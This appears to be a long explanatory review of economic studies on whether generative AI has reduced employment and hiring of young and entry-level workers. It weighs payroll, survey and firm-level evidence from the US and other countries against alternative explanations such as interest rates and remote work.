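In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) to track employment among workers aged 22–24. In the 20% of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, their statistically adjusted employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries. A drop in hiring caused most of the decline, and the pattern appears in most sectors of the economy.

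The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is mostly not good news, because the rate can rise when the workforce shrinks even if the number of hires doesn't. Suppose a company with 100 young employees usually hires 40 a year and cuts this to 30. Once its young workforce has shrunk to 75, hiring 30 people is again a rate of 40%, though ten fewer people get a job there each year than before.

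Tucker found that hiring began to fall immediately after ChatGPT came out. That sequence is consistent with AI as a cause, but hardly any employer could have replaced a junior with a chatbot in late 2022. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, Neale Mahoney and two co-authors at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research call the timing "somewhat surprising" for that reason. Some of Tucker's estimates show trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and he attributes up to a quarter of the relative employment decline to interest rates.

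### Comparing ages as well as jobs

A bad year for banks hurts bankers of every age. To remove such effects, Meng and Chen used a triple difference, which compares young workers' losses in exposed jobs with those of older workers. In an invented town, each of these four groups starts with 100 jobs:

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 90 | 105 | −15 |
| Older workers | 103 | 105 | −2 |

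Employment in exposed jobs fell behind employment in other jobs by 15 among young workers and by 2 among older workers, so the triple difference is −15 − (−2) = −13. But young workers lost only ten exposed jobs, and the result would be the same if they had lost none and their other jobs had grown to 115. A negative triple difference therefore shows that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind, but not that any of their jobs disappeared.

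Using the QWI, Meng and Chen found a triple difference of −17.8 log points, or about 16%, between 2022 and the end of 2025. They compared ages 22–24 with ages 35–44, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. They then made the same comparison, with the same ranking of industries, for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. These are the changes in employment in log points, for the 21 states with records going back far enough:

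| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The industries now most exposed to AI shed young workers on much the same scale twice before language models existed, so a gap of this size is not enough to show that AI caused it. Employers in these industries may keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners whenever they need to save money.

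But there has been no recession since 2022, and older workers in exposed industries have gained jobs, whereas they lost them in both earlier periods. Meng and Chen also examined 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the recession. The triple difference was between −8.4 and +8.3 points in nearly all of them, so the recent figure is unusual for a growing economy. They chose these historical comparisons after seeing their main results and call them exploratory.

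Exposure is also hard to separate from other differences between sectors. Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among industries 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. Such a gap almost never appeared when any industry could receive any score, but it appeared about 12% of the time when industries could swap scores only within their own broad sector. This result is weaker support for AI as the explanation than Tucker's finding that the pattern holds across most sectors.

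### A weaker result in the household survey

Meng and Chen repeated the comparison by occupation with the CPS, using ages 22–25 and 30–49. Between 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026, the triple difference was −12.7 log points, or about 12%. Young people's employment grew by only 0.2 log points in exposed occupations and by 7.9 in others. Older workers' employment grew by 8.6 log points in exposed occupations and 3.6 in others. About two-fifths of the gap therefore comes from older workers' employment growing faster in exposed occupations than in others, and none comes from a fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations.

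The survey's gap also appears late. It averaged −1.8 points from November 2022 to June 2025, indistinguishable from zero, while ADP's kept-pace shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025. Meng and Chen calculate that the survey had a good chance of detecting a gap of 11 points or more in that period, so it probably should have detected one as large as ADP's, although the two studies group occupations differently.

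The CPS estimate also depends on how the researchers add up the data. The −12.7 comes from totalling employment across the country first, so large occupations count for more. Meng and Chen also gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, so a rare occupation in Wyoming counts as much as customer service in California. With equal weights, the gap shrinks to −2.0 points and is no longer statistically significant. The same change leaves the QWI estimate at about −16 points nationally and −20 in the 21 states.

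National totals are better for counting lost jobs. The equal-weight method also ignores any combination in which the survey found nobody, so it can miss jobs that vanish altogether. But it is a reasonable alternative, and the effect nearly disappears under it, so the survey only weakly confirms the payroll records. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) support them better, at least on the direction of the effect.

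The contrast between the two sources is similar when observed exposure, which is based on what people use Claude for, replaces the 2023 GPT-4 ratings. The QWI gap in the second half of 2025 is then −14.4 points rather than −15.6. The CPS gap shrinks from −12.7 points to −7.6 and is not statistically significant.

In both sources, the gap is largest among the youngest workers. In the CPS, it is about −13 points at ages 22–25, −8 at 26–29 and zero at 30–34. In the QWI, it is −15 at ages 22–24 and −3 at 25–34.

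Meng and Chen also show that the common finding that reduced hiring is responsible for the decline depends partly on what counts as a hire. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one departure to the quarter's totals without changing end-of-quarter employment. If the count includes only hires who are still there when the quarter ends, as Tucker's main measure does, lower hiring accounts for 14.8 points of the 23.7-point relative decline and departures account for 8.9. If it includes all hires, lower hiring accounts for 4.6 points of the same decline and departures account for 19.1.

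### Unemployment among exposed workers

People who lose a job to AI and can't find another should appear in the unemployment figures. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey (CPS) to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

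Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. It would easily detect a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which they describe as that rate doubling from 3% to 6%. Employers have not come close to laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs, which would raise the group's rate to 43% and the national rate to 13%.

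However, smaller losses could go unnoticed. A quarter of US workers is about 40 million people, so one percentage point of that group is about 400,000, equal to roughly one in twenty white-collar workers in their early twenties. The comparison also leaves out people looking for their first job, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

Lichtenberg reported that McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and again found that unemployment had not risen more for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks in any O*NET occupation, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. He also predicted that AI will not have raised unemployment noticeably by July 2027.

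The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organisation, reached a similar conclusion using different exposure scores. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, EIG's 2025 study found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. SIEPR extended that analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

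The Budget Lab at Yale looked instead for workers shifting from one occupation to another. Its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against mass displacement by mid-2025, but it doesn't show much about entry-level workers, because the mix stays the same if a bank replaces its junior analysts with senior ones.

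### Fewer people getting in

The clearest sign of trouble in the CPS is that fewer young people are starting jobs in the most exposed occupations. Because the survey interviews the same households in consecutive months, Massenkoff and McCrory could count 22–25-year-olds who reported a job they hadn't had the month before. About 2% a month start work in occupations with no observed exposure, and this rate has been steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into these occupations is 14% lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

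The 14% is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Young people who don't enter an exposed job may have kept the job they had, found a different one or gone back to college. According to TechInformed, the chart originally had the labels for exposed and unexposed jobs swapped, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March. Anyone using an early copy could easily draw the opposite conclusion.

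Economists at the Dallas Fed used the same survey to study why fewer young workers were employed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports that employment is lower mainly because fewer people move straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate into a job. Layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed play little part.

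In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, the Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined each worker's exposure to AI with AI adoption in the worker's industry. They measured adoption by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the chance of finding a job when unemployed and the rate of switching employers have both fallen more for workers high on both measures than for other workers. Their risk of losing a job has changed little relative to that of other workers.

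Unlike SIEPR, Ahn and Carollo find that unemployment has risen more for these workers than for other groups. Adding adoption to the measure may explain the difference, since exposed workers are at less risk in industries that don't use AI.

They estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points. That is roughly 340,000 people of all ages, and the estimate is very uncertain. Most of the comparisons above could not detect an effect this small, so the estimate is consistent with the other findings. It could fall, because job-finding among the affected workers has recently shown signs of recovery.

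### Young people in general

Recent graduates have weak job figures, but these don't separate jobs exposed to AI from other jobs. The New York Fed, which tracks graduates aged 22–27, estimated that about 5.7% were unemployed in the last quarter of 2025. Of those with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, the highest share since 2020. In the first quarter of 2026, unemployment was still 5.7% and underemployment was 41.5%, according to Quartz (2026). SIEPR puts the rise in unemployment over three years at 1.6 percentage points.

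A narrower age band gives a much worse figure. HR Dive reported that 9.7% of graduates aged 20–24 were unemployed in September 2025, compared with 6.8% a year earlier, though many of them had only just left college. It also described Cleveland Fed research on people aged 22–27. Between June 2024 and June 2025, 37.1% of unemployed graduates found work or gave up the search each month, compared with 41.5% of unemployed people who had only finished high school. A degree normally helps people find work, so the lower rate for graduates is a bad sign for them in particular.

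Yet young people without degrees are struggling too. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* reports that the labour market's weakness is almost entirely among the young, for reasons that remain unclear. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because some jobs that don't require a degree, such as customer service, are among the most exposed to AI. But young people without degrees are much less likely than graduates to work in exposed occupations, so at least part of the rise in graduate unemployment probably has nothing to do with AI.

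## Looking at firms that use AI

National statistics show that young workers have lost ground in exposed jobs, but not whether their employers use AI. Two law firms with the same mix of junior lawyers and clerks have the same exposure score, even if only one uses AI. If AI is replacing beginners, junior employment should fall at the firm that uses it relative to the firm that doesn't. Economists have made this comparison several times. In one study, American companies that adopted AI had about 9% fewer juniors than they otherwise would have, while another found 12% more, and Danish records show no difference.

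### How comparing firms can mislead

Companies don't adopt AI at random. One that is winning customers has money for new software and also needs more graduates, so a study can attribute growth to AI that would have happened anyway. Economists usually address this by taking the change in junior employment at firms that adopted AI and subtracting the change at other firms over the same period. This removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as size, but not of differences that arise when a firm adopts AI, such as a new round of investment.

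Adoption is also hard to observe. An employer may have no AI policy while half its staff use a chatbot every week. A researcher who counts that employer as a non-adopter puts AI users in the comparison group, which makes any effect look smaller.

The comparison also doesn't show how the total number of junior jobs changes across both groups of firms. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 juniors. One adopts AI, takes clients from its rival and grows to 110 juniors, while the rival shrinks to 80. The adopter now has 38% more juniors than the rival, but the two firms together employ ten fewer than before. If both firms instead stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would show no effect.

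### Fewer juniors at American adopters

The most cited study of this kind is *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), by the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger. They used online career profiles and nearly 200 million job advertisements from 281,111 US firms. To identify adopters, they found the 603,152 advertisements that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", then used a language model to select those that sought someone to bring generative AI into the firm's own work. That left about 132,000 advertisements from 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the firms in the sample.

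From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The junior decline came from adopters hiring fewer juniors, as in the ADP payroll records. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

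Firms that adopt AI are larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and more of their juniors have highly exposed jobs (47% compared with 22%). If exposed jobs were shrinking everywhere for some other reason, adopters would lose more juniors even if AI had no effect. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared highly exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm and quarter. The number of highly exposed junior jobs at adopters fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones, beyond any such change at non-adopters, while the number of highly exposed senior jobs kept growing.

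The researchers also matched the job advertisements of 1,000 firms to O\*NET tasks. After ChatGPT's release, adopters removed highly exposed tasks from junior advertisements more than other firms did, but not from senior ones. The result for juniors is only marginally significant, but general cost-cutting would not produce this pattern. The researchers found no sign that juniors were taking over tasks from seniors, which is how AI might have created new work for beginners.

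Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 firms had advertised for anyone to introduce AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, because not hiring someone costs less than dismissing them later. If so, some of the loss could be reversed if AI does less than employers expected. When the researchers measured from the date of each firm's first advertisement for someone to introduce AI, the fall began about two quarters later and reached 8% after two years. That delay is hard to reconcile with a fall that began in early 2023, unless the earliest adopters account for much of it.

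Even if the result is correct, it implies a small national loss. Adopters account for about 16% of employment in the sample, and juniors make up a smaller share of their workers than at other firms, so a 9% fall in their junior employment would remove at most about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the sample, if other firms were unaffected. The true figure could be higher, because the method misses firms that use AI without advertising for a specialist and leaves out about 800 of the largest employers.

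### Growing companies buy more AI

Payments give a more direct measure of adoption than job advertisements. Ramp processes companies' card payments and bills, so it can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked these payments to career profiles at 21,559 US firms. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, then ranked adopters by their early AI spending per employee.

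At firms in the top third, total employment was 10.2% higher over the two years after adopting AI than at similar firms that had not yet adopted it, and entry-level employment was 12% higher. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. Since entry-level jobs grew slightly faster than the rest, firms in the top third do not seem to have been replacing beginners with experienced staff.

Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so they compared early adopters with later ones, which are more similar to them than firms that never adopt. But a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire people in the same month, and the hiring would then look like an effect of AI. The ranking may make this worse because it divides AI spending by the number of employees just before adoption, so a company with few staff and big plans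 looks like a heavy user. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies.

Ramp's data also contain evidence of replacement among freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms that were paying for workers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT. More than half of them had stopped by the second quarter of 2025. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each $1 drop in marketplace spending came with only $0.03 more spending on AI. Stevens reads this as a large cost saving, but the ratio would be just as low if firms had cut freelancers for reasons unrelated to AI. He also notes that spending at these firms was unusually high in late 2021, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. Still, companies can end a freelance contract more easily than a job, so it would make sense for replacement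 to show up there early.

### One coding tool, opposite results

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, with similar companies that don't. The sample covered about 26,000 companies from 2018 to 2024. Companies with Copilot were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and the increase was larger where more of the staff used it. They were 6.6% more likely to hire an entry-level engineer, according to *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Amor's interview with Mar Carpanelli of LinkedIn.

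This measure records whether a company hired anyone, not how many people it hired. A company that used to hire 20 engineers a month and now hires five would show no change. Carpanelli also told Amor that early adopters tend to have more resources than other firms, and that the hiring result "deserves a fresh look" because coding tools have since moved from suggesting lines to carrying out whole assignments.

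Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a way to avoid the problem that growing firms buy more AI. They studied 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's non-AI service for managing code. Each company's contract had a review date, set before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. GitHub's sales staff could use the review to offer Copilot, so companies with earlier reviews tended to buy it sooner, for a reason unrelated to how fast they were growing.

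A simple comparison of companies before and after they bought Copilot gave a result like Baird's: software engineering employment rose by 1.8%. But it had already been growing faster at the companies that went on to buy Copilot. The review dates gave the opposite answer. A year after a review, hiring for technical jobs was 8.7 log points lower than it would otherwise have been. The review had raised the share of companies with Copilot by only 19.3 percentage points, so if it affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on the companies it persuaded must be about five times as large:

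*−8.7 ÷ 0.193 = −45 log points, or a 36% fall in hiring*

Junior software hiring fell by about 45%, but departures did not rise. Raymond and Dillon found no change in junior hiring for systems and infrastructure work, which involves less coding, or in the hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whom Copilot doesn't help. A general hiring freeze should have affected those jobs too.

These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65% for technical hiring and from 1% to 85% for junior software hiring. The estimates also apply only to companies that bought Copilot because of a review, and people whom those companies didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. But the study is the best answer so far to the objection that adopters were different to begin with, and addressing that objection changed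 the estimate from a small gain to a large loss.

### Denmark's adopters look like everyone else

The strongest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The survey took place in late 2024 and covered 7,000 workplaces. Because they had surveyed workers directly, they did not have to guess from job advertisements which employers had adopted AI. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation.

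Young workers have lost ground in several of these occupations in Denmark too. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots than at those that didn't. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the most that adoption could explain is:

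*0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points*

That is less than a quarter of the decline. It is also hard to reconcile with the American result, even allowing for chance. A 9% fall in early-career jobs would lower an 8% share by about 0.7 points, twice the largest drop consistent with the Danish estimates.

The Danish workers used AI, and many said it saved them time. At workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI's output. The share of exposed work that turned into lost jobs, one of the factors multiplied to estimate job losses, was therefore close to zero at these employers, at least for the first two years.

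The study's main weakness is its comparison group. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job, so the study compares heavier use with lighter use. It also could not detect a hiring freeze that spread to all employers, whether or not they had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes, along with the state of the economy, as possible reasons for the national decline.

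### Young workers in other countries

Researchers elsewhere have mostly compared exposed jobs with other jobs, without observing which employers use AI. In Sweden, records of the whole workforce up to June 2025 show that employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. For people over 50, it rose by 1.5%. The figure for young Swedes is close to the 5–7% in the ADP records for the most exposed American jobs, when jobs are compared within the same company.

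ProMarket reports that nearly all of the Swedish fall came from reduced hiring. The change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, which limits their choice of whom to lay off. According to Meng and Chen, the Swedish researchers treat these rules as another possible explanation and do not take the age pattern alone as proof that AI is replacing people.

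Meng and Chen also describe French research on permanent contracts, which found that employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs and also let fewer go. However, PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) shows French job advertisements growing at much the same rate at every level of exposure. Both findings can be right, because advertisements cover workers of all ages and a shift from junior to senior posts would leave the total unchanged.

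ML6, an AI consultancy, reports that economists at Rabobank found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, employment of 15–24-year-olds fell by more than 13% in the most exposed occupations, while employment in other occupations rose by 3%. Dividing the first group's ratio of final to initial employment by the second's, as in the American payroll study, gives a shortfall of about 16%, compared with 15% in the United States in July 2025. But the Dutch age band includes many students with part-time jobs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

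*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Teeselink, 2025) compared UK firms by how exposed their staff's work is to AI. The more exposed firms reduced employment, mainly in junior posts. The study measures what AI could do at each firm rather than the firm's actual use of AI, though it is sometimes listed with studies of adopters.

British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that entry-level hires are 14–29% lower than in 2019 and senior hires are 5–21% higher across the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The decline in entry-level hiring therefore extends beyond the United States and ADP's clients. This does not establish that AI is the cause, because the four countries also share a recent history of remote work and higher interest rates.

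### Why the studies disagree

The studies that do observe adoption differ in what they count as adoption and in when their data end:

| Study | What counts as adopting AI | Data end | Juniors at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to introduce it | March 2025 | Employment 9% lower |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Paying AI suppliers, heaviest third | February 2026 | Employment 12% higher |
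| Baird and colleagues | Having Copilot | 2024 | 6.6% likelier to hire in a month |
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot after a contract review | June 2025 | Software hiring 45% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | December 2024 | No detectable difference |

Most of the positive results probably arise because the firms were already growing before they adopted AI. The Copilot studies are the best evidence for this, because the estimated effect changed sign for the same set of companies when the researchers stopped comparing buyers with non-buyers. Nobody has yet applied a similar method to Ramp's data, so the 12% describes companies that spend heavily on AI and shouldn't be treated as an effect of the spending.

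The Danish result is harder to explain, because adopters there were not growing unusually fast. The type of adoption may matter. The firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified had hired a specialist to rebuild the work, which is a much larger step than letting staff use a chatbot. The mix of jobs also differs. The Danish sample includes teachers and office clerks, while the largest American estimate is for software, where AI has been most capable. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on young workers when they looked at software developers separately, but that estimate is much less certain because it covers far fewer people.

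Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't will understate the loss of junior jobs if employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work. If firms that use AI take business from those that don't, the comparisons can overstate or understate the loss. Firm studies are therefore better for learning whether AI can reduce junior hiring than for estimating how large the national loss is. On present evidence it probably can reduce junior hiring, at least in programming. None of the data cover the second half of 2026, when agents were doing much longer tasks than the chatbots and coding assistants in most of these studies.

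### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Employers' own explanations for layoffs seem to avoid these problems. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all ages, Fortune reported in December. Even if all of them were in the United States, they would make up about 0.2% of the jobs the country loses in a normal year.

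The count misses jobs lost through reduced hiring, which is the kind of loss that most of the evidence points to. For example, a bank with 200 junior analysts might lose 50 each year to departures and promotions. If it hires 20 replacements instead of 50, it has 30 fewer junior posts after a year, a cut of 15%, without laying anyone off or announcing anything. It never advertises those 30 posts, so the graduates who would have filled them don't know they missed out. Human resources executives similarly see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in hiring that companies avoid, according to SIEPR.

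Some of the 208,000 layoffs probably had other causes. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* recounts that Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, cited AI when he laid off 40% of its staff. SIEPR writes that some companies citing AI appear to be correcting over-hiring during the pandemic or freeing up cash to invest in AI. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI hasn't displaced those workers in the usual sense because it isn't doing their work. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian advises readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame AI for layoffs. His study can't show that any particular executive is wrong, since hiring can rise on average while some companies replace people with AI.

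So the count is too low for lost openings and may be too high for dismissals caused by AI. No one can calculate how far these errors offset each other, so adjusting the 208,000 by a guessed factor would not produce a useful estimate of entry-level losses.

### What employers expect and report

Employers' plans have so far been a poor guide to how AI affects entry-level jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, which extend almost a year past the survey, juniors at firms adopting AI became less likely to leave, and junior jobs were lost because those firms hired fewer juniors. The managers may have been right that AI would hurt beginners but wrong about how. The same caution applies to the World Economic Forum's survey of employers' plans.

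Senior executives who describe what has already happened report much less. Kharazian and colleagues note that about 69% of firms were using AI in a survey covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and Humlum and Vestergaard add that executives saw only limited effects on employment. But an executive asked about total employment could easily overlook a smaller graduate intake.

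A company can also publish its own hiring record, as Anthropic did for entry-level technical jobs in its October 2026 report *The Changing Nature of Work at Anthropic*. Few employers use AI as heavily, so its experience could be an early sign of what others will do. But Anthropic is also growing very fast. If a company triples its projects while AI halves the number of juniors each project needs, it employs 50% more juniors. A slower-growing company that also halved the number of juniors per project could end up employing fewer.

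## Separating AI from other causes

The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs. Graduates hold many of them, and people can often do them from home. A shock to graduates or to remote teams would therefore look like an effect of AI in any study that only compares exposed jobs with other jobs. But another explanation has to account for both why exposed jobs did worse than others and why young workers in those jobs did worse than older ones.

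Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes in the ADP payroll records by holding features of occupations constant. For remote work, for example, they in effect compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones that offer about as much of it. The table shows employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile of occupations relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

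| Held constant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees | −8.0 |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the original one.

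### Interest rates

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Borrowing became more expensive, and companies that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate rises are the most plausible explanation for what has happened to young workers so far. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but much of their case rests on dates that anyone can check.

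Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, but ChatGPT did not come out until November. By June 2023, young software engineers and customer service workers had already seen almost half of the employment decline that the payroll study reported for them. At that point, companies had been able to build ChatGPT into their own software for only three months, and OpenAI did not release a business version with security assurances until August. Employers across the country can hardly have reorganised their work around ChatGPT in that time.

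Iscenko and Curto Millet think interest rate rises hit exposed jobs hardest because many of those jobs are in sectors that are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in these sectors (information, finance, and professional and technical services), compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell further than those for other jobs in early 2020, when language models could not have been the cause.

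A hiring slowdown could explain the age pattern. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. A much milder slowdown could match ADP's payroll records, which show the youngest group shrinking by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles. If this occupation permanently cut its intake of 22-year-olds by 13%, its youngest group would shrink by about that much after three and a half years.

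This arithmetic applies to any hiring slowdown, including one that AI causes, and does not explain why hiring slowed more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They also found that young workers in the most exposed jobs lost ground in occupations with both high and low sensitivity to rates.

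However, their sensitivity scores come from research on interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries. The scores also group occupations more coarsely than the AI scores do and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. If the 2022 rate increases hurt software start-ups in a way earlier ones had not, the control would miss it. So the nearly unchanged estimate of −17.8 is weaker evidence than it looks. Meng and Chen likewise conclude that their own measure of sensitivity to monetary policy cannot exclude interest rates as a cause.

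Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, controlled for interest rates differently and got the opposite result. They used unemployment insurance claims for 22 broad groups of occupations. When they ignored interest rates, the risk of unemployment appeared to rise strongly with AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. When they let the relationship between exposure and risk vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, that effect disappeared. But there is only one national policy rate, and it rose over the same months as several other changes, so a model like this can attribute the effects of those changes to interest rates.

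Interest rates have since stabilised and fallen, while the payroll gap has kept widening. This is some evidence that rates are not the whole explanation, but it is weaker than it first seems, because employment can keep falling for some time after hiring stabilises. In the invented occupation, a permanent cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group for four years, until everyone in it was hired after the cut. The adjustment should be quicker among real young workers, who change jobs often.

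### Remote work

Beginners learn much of their work from the people around them. When those people work from home, a junior may take up more of a senior colleague's time and learn more slowly. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) models hiring around these two effects. Suppose a junior produces $50 of work an hour and needs 12 minutes of supervision from a senior whose time is worth $100 an hour. The employer gains $30 an hour before paying the junior. If remote supervision takes 21 minutes, the gain falls to $15. Employers also hire juniors partly because they will become seniors, and slower learning delays that.

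The best evidence for this mechanism comes from software engineers at one large company. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) reports that people received more feedback when they worked next to their colleagues, and that younger workers lost the most when they worked apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it resumed hiring beginners, but only for teams whose members worked in the same place. AI and interest rates should have affected both kinds of team, so remote work is the most natural explanation for the difference. However, one company is a narrow basis for a national conclusion.

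Emanuel and her co-authors also estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Young graduates' unemployment rate rose by almost one percentage point in occupations that can be done remotely. In other occupations, the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The pattern persists when the researchers hold AI exposure constant, but other changes that affected office jobs could account for part of it.

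Lambert and Schindler compared the two explanations directly, using 243 million new hires from online career profiles in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They measured remote work by the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered it in 2021–22, and AI exposure by the 2023 scores. The two measures rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. The table shows how much further, in percentage points, the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 in occupations one standard deviation higher on each measure.

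| Measure | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

The apparent effect of AI shrinks by about 70% once remote work is included in the comparison, while that of remote work shrinks by only 16%. In the ADP records, including the same remote-work data reduces the AI gap by just 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the data.

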